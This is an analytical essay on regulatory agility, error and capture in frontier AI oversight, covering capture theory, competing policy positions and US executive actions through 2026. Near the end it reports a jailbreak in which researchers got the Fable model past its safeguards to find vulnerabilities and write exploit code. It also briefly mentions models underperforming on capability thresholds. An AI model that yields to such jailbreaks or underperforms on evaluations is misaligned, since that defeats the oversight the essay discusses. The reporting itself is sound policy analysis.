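# Regulatory agility, regulatory error and the oversight of frontier AI

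## What agility, error and capture mean for a regulator

Governments everywhere regulate dangerous products such as medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors in much the same way. A legislature passes a law, an agency turns it into detailed rules, and inspectors check whether companies follow them. This arrangement fits frontier AI badly, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, because laws take years to write and the models change within months.

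The European Union's AI Act, a binding law that covers AI across most of the economy, is the clearest example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot most people now have in mind when they talk about regulating AI. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, only four months after ChatGPT, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. The European Parliament voted on its version of the Act in June 2023, the law entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models only from August 2026.

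Expert forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) note that the leading mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to be unable to solve the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, for at least several years. OpenAI soon reported that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%. A legislator who relied on Tao's forecast would have had the timing wrong.

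Many people therefore want regulatory agility, the ability to make, test and change rules in weeks or months instead of years. Some frameworks already allow much of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary guidance on AI risk a living document and promises to review it regularly, as Kolt and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but the Commission can alter certain provisions without reopening it, and technical standards and a code of practice fill in much of the detail. President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023 without a vote in Congress, and President Trump revoked it the same way fifteen months later.

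### The Collingridge dilemma

Worry about the timing of regulation is much older than frontier AI. Adam Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) links the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to outrun law, to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by the British scholar David Collingridge. Collingridge argued that society can avoid a technology's harms only if people know the harms are coming and can still change the technology, but that usually only one of these is true. He wrote that in a technology's early stages, "when it can be controlled", "not enough can be known about its harmful ..." to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

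His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but by then so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not think that better forecasting would help. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that he followed Karl Popper in holding that nobody can ever fully justify a decision, and that he thought people who decide about new technologies act in ignorance, without even reliable probabilities. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake in it can be found quickly and cheaply, does little damage in the meantime, and can be undone quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling,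 in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts, get much less attention than the dilemma itself.

Agile regulation applies this advice to the rule, but Collingridge was mainly concerned with the technology. A rule can be easy to change even when the technology is not. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and thousands of people copy them, the regulator can quickly rewrite its rule but cannot get the weights back.

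Croy's objection to Collingridge seems to me-too easy to wave away and harder to answer.

Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, because somebody has to watch for errors, bear the damage they do and undo them. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring the pollution. Knowing that mistakes will happen also does not show that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy thinks most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance of their consequences and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. So an agile regulator still needs some foresight, at least about which mistakes would be grave or permanent.

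The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, credits industrial democracies with real success in three kinds of case. The first is a new technology with a familiar hazard, such as a new engine that emits a known pollutant. The second is a technology, such as nuclear power or civil aviation, whose hazard is hard to calculate but confined to a limited number of facilities that competent organisations run and inspectors can watch. The third is scientific research that is dangerous in itself, before anyone has deployed a technology based on it. Control has proved harder where the hazard is new, where it depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a loose and spreading set of capabilities. Frontier AI looks like a mixture. Its hazards are new and its uses spread everywhere, but few companies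 build the models, so a regulator has only a small number of developers to oversee.

### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

A regulatory error is a rule or decision that turns out to be too strict, such as keeping a safe medicine off the market, or too lax, such as approving a harmful one. A single rule can be too strict in one respect and too lax in another. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that the authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the boilers, which exploded.

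Officials usually get more blame for laxity than for excessive caution. The standard explanation comes from medicines. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and has a doctor and perhaps a lawyer, while the family of a patient who died waiting for a good drug to be approved has usually never heard of it. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore lean towards caution. This explanation is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Excessive strictness is also harder to discover, because a ban prevents the experience that would have shown the product to be safe.

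It would be a mistake to apply this to AI unchanged. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, innovation tends to bring benefits that are concrete, immediate and private, while its harms are diffuse, delayed and collective. A company that has to postpone a model knows what the delay costs and can complain to a minister immediately. The people a premature release would hurt do not yet know that they would be affected. Regulators therefore face pressure to be less strict until something goes wrong, when they are blamed for having been too lax.

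The name given to a rule change matters. A correction tightens or loosens a rule in response to evidence that the rule was wrong. A rollback weakens, delays or removes a rule for any reason. Some rollbacks are corrections, but others are called corrections even though they don't respond to such evidence.

### Capture

Capture is the usual explanation for regulators' errors and lack of agility. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that paper, but the idea has been associated with him ever since.

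Stigler asked why an industry with political power would seek rules when it could seek cash. He argued that a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share of it, while a limit on entry keeps them out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled American air routes, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser in states with more trucks on farms, better roads, and longer average rail hauls, where trucks competed less. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

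The truck study is clever, but it infers the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this test is much too easy to pass, because every rule benefits someone. They define capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. To establish it, a critic must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

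Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two forms of capture that people often confuse. Entry-barrier capture, the kind that interested Stigler, produces rules that shut out rivals. Corrosive capture weakens rules or their enforcement, which lowers the industry's costs. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that corrosive capture is probably now more common. They would be more hesitant to call it capture when elected legislators openly loosen a law than when an agency quietly stops enforcing one.

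Both forms are plausible in AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems. Brookings warned that licences protect those who already hold them. Nine days after his testimony, Altman said that OpenAI would leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI had asked for a rule that might burden its rivals and resisted one that would burden itself. This is suggestive, but it falls well short of meeting the third test.

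The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the entry-barrier worry further. It argues that sincere safety advocates can give moral cover to large developers who want costly rules because small competitors cannot afford them. This could happen, but the argument mostly shows a motive, and rules can favour big firms even when nobody has manipulated them. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about American drug approval. He says that proving a medicine is safe and effective is expensive and that large firms bear the cost more easily, but that the requirement may still benefit the public on balance.

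Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express in simple algebra. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. The regulation is worth having if B − K is at least some threshold η ≥ 0. Capture is weak if B − K − C is still at least η, and strong if it is lower. Weak capture is a reason to repair the regulation, and only strong capture, which they suspect is rare, justifies scrapping or replacing it.

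### Seeing, judging and stopping

A regulator's ability to repair anything depends on its oversight, which is separate from how strict its rules are. Effective oversight is the power to find out what a company is doing, judge it independently, and make the company change or stop. This definition builds on the two conditions in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, knowledge of the danger and the capacity to intervene. That capacity includes technical skill, legal authority and political support.

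Judging is treated separately because a regulator can hold all the company's documents and still need the company to explain them. Moss and Carpenter report an argument by the political scientist Nolan McCarty that in complex fields decisions may favour industry even when officials honestly pursue the public interest, because the officials depend on industry for specialised information. Frontier AI is about as complex as any regulated field. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right, and concluded that the companies should set the limits themselves. A lack of expertise in government could equally be a reason for governments to hire people who have it.

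Oversight can be strong under a loose rule if the agency receives accident reports, tests models with its own staff and can halt a release. Without inspectors, even a strict rule provides weak oversight. A government can therefore loosen a rule without weakening its oversight of the industry, and its oversight can weaken even if the rule stays the same.

### Four questions to ask of any change

The evidence that a rule was wrong might come from an accident, a trial, an inspection or a record of what compliance cost. A rule might also be changed because of nothing more than a lobbying campaign or an election. Kolt and colleagues observe that the official frameworks they compared do not specify what information should trigger a change. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would need to learn before it took an application off its high-risk list. They do not regard this as necessarily a defect,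 since very detailed rules cannot anticipate everything. But it does make it harder to tell whether a regulator is correcting an error or giving in to pressure.

To judge whether a rule change reflects capture, it helps to know who asked for it, who was heard, and who else wanted it. An industry can be right that a rule is bad, so its request alone doesn't show capture or rule it out. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers treated this as a classic favour to existing stations. But Moss and Carpenter cite research that found essentially no evidence of capture, since listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

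It is fairest to measure how long a change took from the day the evidence became available, which may be long before the agency opened a file. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser think delay is normal, because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability to revision. Speed alone doesn't show that a change was good, though, since a regulator under pressure can abandon a sound rule in a week.

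When a regulator considers loosening a rule, the question that deserves the most weight is what it could still see and stop afterwards. If it still receives reports, has its own experts to read them and keeps the power to halt, it can find and fix a mistaken loosening. If it lost those powers along with the rule, it may discover the next error only through the harm it causes.

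## The arguments for and against letting regulators be wrong

Almost everyone who writes about regulating frontier AI expects the first rules to contain mistakes. They disagree about which mistakes do more damage and how long those mistakes last. Some writers would regulate now and revise often. Others would build the government's expertise and leave most rules for later. Still others would keep new rules to a minimum because mistaken ones are hard to remove. Critics of the industry want binding rules because they expect companies to exploit any rule that is easy to change.

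### Regulate now and revise

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue in The Regulatory Review that the usual choice between acting too early and acting too late is false because it assumes that "we only have one shot at regulating AI". People can change rules once they understand more, so a government can act early without having to be right. They call inaction "not just a pause but a decision", and waiting doesn't avoid error either, because AI goes on changing society in the meantime.

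In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American agencies that already practise planned adaptation. By this they mean that a government commits in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch, and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts before it does so. A rule that changes only because of a disaster, or because its opponents have worn it down, doesn't count.

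Air pollution is their best example. Since 1980 Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the science on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The agency tightened some limits after these reviews and relaxed others. For soot and dust, it also changed what it measured, moving from visible black smoke to particles under 10 micrometres when studies linked smaller particles to illness, and later adding a limit for particles under 2.5 micrometres.

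Congress also funded ten years of research timed to inform the coming reviews of the particle limit. McCray and colleagues think the prospect of a review makes such research worth funding, since few people have a reason to find out whether a decision was right once it looks permanent.

Programmes like this are rare. McCray and colleagues assembled 32 federal initiatives meant to update rules, and only five met their definition, covering air pollution, air safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. Six of the others were promises of regular review that they could not confirm anyone had kept. The road-safety agency studied whether its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the results to adjust a rule. All five programmes that met the definition originated outside the agencies they applied to.

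Officials have legitimate reasons to dislike revision. A rule that everyone expects to change is hard to enforce, reviews use up a small budget, and an agency that keeps changing its mind looks weak. The more serious difficulty is political. McCray and colleagues speculate in a footnote that public-interest groups fear being at a disadvantage against companies if both sides must fight over the same rules "again and again". Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser's opening example, the European Commission's plan to revise the AI Act, supports that fear, since they report that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind it. They ask readers to set the politics aside, but politics may decide whether a revision corrects a rule or rolls it back.

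Defenders of revision can point to institutional design. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule, so an official who wants to weaken a sound rule has to contradict the assessors openly. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, independent in 1975. The year before, cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations.

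This is a good safeguard, but there is little evidence for it. McCray and colleagues studied whether these programmes learned and adapted, not whether they resisted industry pressure. The EPA has also often missed its five-year deadline, and started several reviews only after opponents sued. Even if reviews were on time, a five-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI.

### Build the capacity first

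Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that regulators know too little, but they would delay most of the rules instead of planning to revise them. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to control it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for proof will start too late.

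Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to spend now on the ability to regulate. Companies would report to a government office on their most capable models and publish the less sensitive information. The law would protect employees who warned of serious dangers. Governments would hire experts, test models, share results with allies and help companies guard their model weights against theft. Winter and Bullock think these measures would cost companies very little, so taxpayers would pay for them. The "radical" part is that governments would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on them. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for if it has a 5% chance of improving a transition this large.

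The rest of the case doesn't depend on that last argument, which is too broad. It would justify nearly any expense that might help, so a minister with a limited budget couldn't use it to choose between two of them.

The history of recent AI laws supports the case better. *A Moving Target*, by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes how the drafters of the EU's AI Act first aimed at finished applications, then had to add rules for general-purpose models. Those rules relied on the amount of computing used in training, just before developers began to get better results by giving models more computing time to work on each answer. Leicht's earlier *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) had warned that laws against future dangers are unpopular because their burdens come immediately and their benefits come later. Such laws can also damage their supporters' credibility. Some supporters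 had stressed the risk of AI-made pathogens, and lost credibility when evidence at the time suggested that the risk was still limited. Leicht thought governments had done better with AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models, because these built expertise without provoking much opposition.

Libertarians object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. This seems a fair answer for the measures they list.

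It is harder to say when the government should stop preparing and act. Leicht points out that a new training method can raise a model's abilities almost overnight, so officials might recognise the danger only when it was too late to legislate. The government could pass a law now that takes effect only when a model crosses some threshold, but Leicht doubts that this would work. A vague threshold leaves companies unsure whether the law covers them, while a precise one gives developers a reason to train for the test or have the model underperform on it. Politicians also earn little credit for a law that does nothing yet. Leicht concedes that his case for waiting is weaker if serious danger arrives without smaller accidents first.

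Winter and Bullock can reply that all of this is worse for an unprepared government. If the public suddenly demands action, officials with no staff and no information will probably regulate harshly and badly. This is a persuasive argument for building capacity, but it doesn't settle when to use it. The measures they list would also improve a government's ability to gather and assess information much more than its ability to stop a company. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because governments could use these to entrench themselves or punish opponents. They cite the US government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to be abusing its authority. A government that took their advice might therefore know that a model was dangerous and still need a new law to halt it.

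The capacity may not stay politically neutral, either. When Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument, a reader replied that the US Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will. If a president can replace an agency's leaders for giving unwelcome answers, the experts who advise those leaders are of limited use.

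### Hold back, because mistakes last

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), Adam Thierer argues that the law should treat a new technology as "innocent until proven guilty". He reasons that people discover a product's flaws by using it, so a rule that forbids experimenting with it also stops them from finding those flaws. Such a rule may also target dangers that never appear and miss ones nobody imagined. In his view, courts, product recalls and consumer law can deal with harm once it occurs.

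Thierer also thinks governments "regulate and forget". He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never changed and another 17% had changed only once. Winter and Bullock share some of this worry. They mention the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

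The Deloitte figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts revisions, and a rule that nobody has revised may be sound. McCray and colleagues give Thierer better evidence. They found that successive presidents ordered agencies to review old rules, and that these orders seem to have achieved very little. But the air pollution case in the same paper suggests a different remedy from Thierer's. If a legislature can force an agency to reopen its rules, the persistence of bad rules is a stronger reason to require reviews than to have no rules.

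Winter and Bullock's main objection is that the case for restraint rests on an unstated assumption that AI will remain fairly weak. Nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, however badly governments have regulated nuclear power. If AI acquires comparable military importance, the case for leaving it alone fails too. As a recent example of how quickly this could matter, they cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. They think a company could probably have released such a model to the public without warning and without breaking any law.

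Thierer has an answer, because he never proposed restraint for everything. He accepts strict controls where harm is, among other things, "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and he includes autonomous weapons in that class. In May 2022 he judged that the vast majority of AI products fall outside it. That is still plausible for most products, but the dispute is about a handful of frontier models, and his exception may apply to them. Someone who accepts his whole framework could support strict rules for a model that can break into critical software.

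### Bind the industry, because flexibility lets it in

The fourth position focuses on companies' influence over AI regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that policymakers should treat this influence as an emergency. They report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which was drafted with industry participation, became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. They also argue that companies justify capture partly by claiming that regulators should wait for the technology to mature. On this view, a rule that officials can easily reopen gives the best-funded lobbyists a continuing opportunity to influence it.

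Birhane and colleagues listed 27 ways companies can influence regulation, including lobbying, hiring former officials, funding research and exaggerating what a technology can do. They then looked for these in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that team members had already gathered on the subject. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits and the last negotiations over the AI Act. Two researchers read and marked each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

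They recorded 249 instances, and found at least one in all but 11 of the articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour or interpreting them contentiously. They also found arguments that served to excuse the influence in 49 articles. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

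These numbers depend heavily on the readers' judgement and on which articles were chosen. Before discussion, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had none in common. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own collection but in 3% of the Reuters reports. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure the extent of capture or show that any tactic changed a rule.

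The study's category is also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires evidence that the industry's actions moved policy away from the public interest. A company that breaks a privacy law has not thereby captured the regulator, and the argument that regulation stifles innovation can be useful to a company and also be true. The study gives good reason to think that companies try to influence regulators in many ways, but it offers little evidence of how often they succeed and does not compare flexible rules with rigid ones.

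Rigid rules have a weakness too, because a law that is hard to change preserves any concessions lobbyists won while legislators were writing it. The many alleged breaches of existing law in the study also suggest that a binding rule does little without an agency willing to enforce it.

Supporters of binding rules can still argue that a legislature has to undo a law in public. In mid-2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. An agency can weaken a rule through new guidance or by ceasing to enforce it, and few people may notice. Adaptable agencies also appeal to the industry. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes of the AI company Norm Ai urge regulators to hire technologists, which they expect would make agencies more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI.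 They may be right, and they also want to keep essential safeguards, but their company has a stake in how agencies regulate AI.

### An invented example

The choice between flexible and rigid rules depends partly on quantities, and simple arithmetic helps show which ones matter. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a government adopts an early rule that has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong rule does 10 units of harm a month until someone corrects it. A flexible regulator corrects it in 3 months, so the average harm is 0.4 × 10 × 3 = 12 units. A rigid system takes 24 months, so the average harm is 0.4 × 10 × 24 = 96 units, eight times as much. This comparison considers only how quickly each system corrects a wrong rule.

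But there is a 60% chance that the rule is right. Suppose that under the flexible system industry pressure has a chance q of getting a right rule undone, and that the public then suffers harm of 30 a month for the 12 months until the rule returns. This adds 0.6 × 30 × 12 × q, or 216q, to the cost of flexibility. The flexible system therefore costs 12 + 216q, against 96 for the rigid one, so it costs less only if q is below 84 ÷ 216, or about 39%.

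The limit moves a long way when the harm changes:

| Harm if a right rule is undone | Cost of the flexible system | Flexibility is cheaper while q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a month for 12 months | 12 + 216q | about 39% |
| 300 a month for 12 months | 12 + 2,160q | about 4% |
| 30 a month for 120 months | 12 + 2,160q | about 4% |
| 30 a month for 3 months | 12 + 54q | any value |

With moderate harm, a regulator can give in to pressure fairly often and still do better than a rigid system. If the harm is ten times larger, it does better only if it gives in no more than about once in 25 times. The last row is the most favorable to flexibility. A regulator that notices its mistake and restores the rule within 3 months does better than the rigid system even if it always gives in at first. Reports and inspections make such a quick recovery possible.

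### When a mistake cannot be undone

That quick recovery is possible only if restoring the rule stops the harm. Published model weights are the clearest case where it doesn't, because a government that drops a rule against publishing them and reinstates it three months later cannot recall the copies. Winter and Bullock say that whoever has stolen weights can already use the model's capabilities as they please. The government would have corrected its rule quickly, but the public would face something closer to the third row of the table than the fourth.

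Some harms are permanent. Companies sold thalidomide before anyone had tested it adequately, and it caused thousands of deaths and birth defects. Governments tightened their drug laws afterwards, which protected later patients but did nothing for those already injured. If an AI system helped someone build a biological weapon, a regulator could likewise be left to tighten the rules after the harm was done.

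Some regulatory mistakes are harder to reverse than others, which is a reason to make some safeguards harder to remove. A government can experiment with the format of a safety report because it can reverse a poor choice a month later. It should demand much stronger evidence before it drops a rule that guards against the release of dangerous model weights.

Strict regulation can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a useful medicine. Winter and Bullock argue that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that powerful AI might prevent a war or a pandemic. They therefore dispute the claim that a small chance of catastrophe must outweigh every benefit. This is a fair argument against a general ban on AI development, but a weaker one against a short delay to test a particular model, since most of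 the benefit will still be there afterwards.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The example assumes that nobody can undo a right rule in the rigid system. Legislatures do repeal good laws, and if this happens with probability r and does the same harm, the rigid system's expected loss is 96 + 216r. The flexible system then does better as long as q is less than about 39 percentage points above r. So a critic of flexible rules has to show that they are much easier to undo than rigid ones, not just that industry sometimes gets its way.

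It also treats speed and vulnerability as separate, though they probably come together. The short procedure that lets a regulator fix an error in 3 months may also let a minister remove a good rule in 3 weeks. And a regulator can't fix an error until somebody notices it, which may take far longer than 3 months if companies don't have to report accidents.

The example ignores the burden on companies of planning around rules that keep changing. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may even prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that changes. The example also adds a company's lost income to the public's injuries as if the same people bore both. Finally, it averages disasters with other outcomes, though a society might not survive a disaster to benefit from the better ones.

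The largest gap in the evidence is the value of q. Birhane and colleagues counted how often news articles described attempts at influence, but a regulator's q depends on how often such attempts undo a sound rule. Estimating q would require following many rules over the years, deciding which had been sound, and recording what became of them.

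## United States federal policy, 2023 to 2026: an order revoked, a draft shelved, an accord signed

Between October 2023 and December 2026, two American presidents made, dropped and replaced federal policy on frontier AI several times, nearly always by a signature or a letter rather than a vote in Congress. Some changes were responses to new evidence about what the models could do, while others followed an election or a reported telephone call. In several cases the government published too little for outsiders to be sure what prompted the change.

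### The duty to report safety tests

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make AI companies share their safety test results with the government. These included the results of tests of whether users could trick a model into bypassing its guardrails, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Republicans and the industry thought at the time that he had stretched the Act too far. Much of the rest of his approach was voluntary. In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would test the safety and security of their systems before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

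President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the duty to report. His administration argued that Biden's rules burdened developers and slowed the country down. This may have been a reasonable view, but a president acting within hours of his inauguration was unlikely to know what the reports had cost companies or what officials had learned from them. Because the revocation followed an election, it was a rollback rather than a correction. The charge of capture fits it poorly because Trump had campaigned on it and did it openly.

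In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to evaluate models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies could still have their models tested there voluntarily. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need $84 million a year to do the work in Trump's AI plan. After January 2025 the government could no longer demand test results, and it had few people to judge the ones that companies volunteered.

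### Mythos and the shelved draft

Evidence that this policy was too lax came in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that found the software vulnerabilities Winter and Bullock cite, and said that it was too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition of companies working on their cyber defences. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, quotes the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that intruders who once needed days to get from a break-in to an organisation's most valuable data now needed minutes. He sells protection against intruders, so he has a reason to stress the threat, but Anthropic gave up sales by withholding its model.

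The White House moved quickly at first. It blocked an expansion of Glasswing on 30 April, and three weeks later it had an executive order ready for Trump to sign. The draft would have let developers give the government up to 90 days' access to their most powerful models before release, and would have created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws. It contained no penalties and ruled out licensing.

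Trump called off the signing on 21 May, the day it was due. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* collects the competing accounts. Politico and other outlets reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI and crypto czar, phoned the president that morning and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order. He had begun to object only the night before, saying that the voluntary review might one day become compulsory.

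The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also called and helped change the president's mind. Musk replied that this was false, that he still didn't know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg, too, had talked to Trump only afterwards. Trump said the next morning that the order got in the way of America's lead over China.

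Nobody had learned anything reassuring about Mythos in the meantime, so the shelving looks much more like a response to pressure than to evidence. It is less clear who applied the pressure. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires that the industry's actions plausibly caused the change. The timing of the reported call makes this plausible for Sacks, but the case against Musk and Zuckerberg rests on one newspaper's account, which both men denied. Trump may also have believed what he said about China.

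In October 2025 Sacks called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", in effect accusing the company of entry-barrier capture. A 90-day wait could hurt a small developer more than a large one, but the draft did not require anyone to wait, and technology companies were reportedly trying to cut the 90 days to 14.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed an order after all. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026) identifies two notable differences. The new order added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, and it cut the 90 days to 30. The order gives no technical reason for 30 days, such as an estimate of how long a thorough test takes.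 The number lies between the draft's 90 and the industry's 14 and looks like the result of bargaining.

### How the June order works

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a review process. They had to create a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and decides whether a model scores high enough to be a "covered frontier model".

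A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. This limited release follows the 30 days, so the public may have to wait longer than that.

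Because the threshold is secret, developers can't train a model to stay just below it, which was Leicht's worry about precise thresholds. But the secrecy also makes it harder for them to tell whether a model is covered. Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, expect developers to have a limited view of what would attract the government's interest. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen would not qualify under the order.

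Section 3(c), meant to reassure people like Sacks, provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for releasing a model. Companies that stay out face no penalty, although Levi and colleagues think they could find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners.

The clause only stops officials from using this section of the order as authority to require a licence, and doesn't rule out a requirement under another law. A separate clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by statute. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to force a model off the market.

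### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to Glasswing partners, but has added safeguards that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Fable returned the next day.

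The government therefore had a decisive part in the withdrawal. Its directive did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic could not comply without one. Anthropic's is not the only account of the directive. The American law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed it, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed its end. Bove also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

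The administration said it feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found such a trick. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. It tried the exploit on eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and says all eight produced the same demonstration. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is right, the directive was too strict, because it removed a product for doing something its competitors' products could also do.

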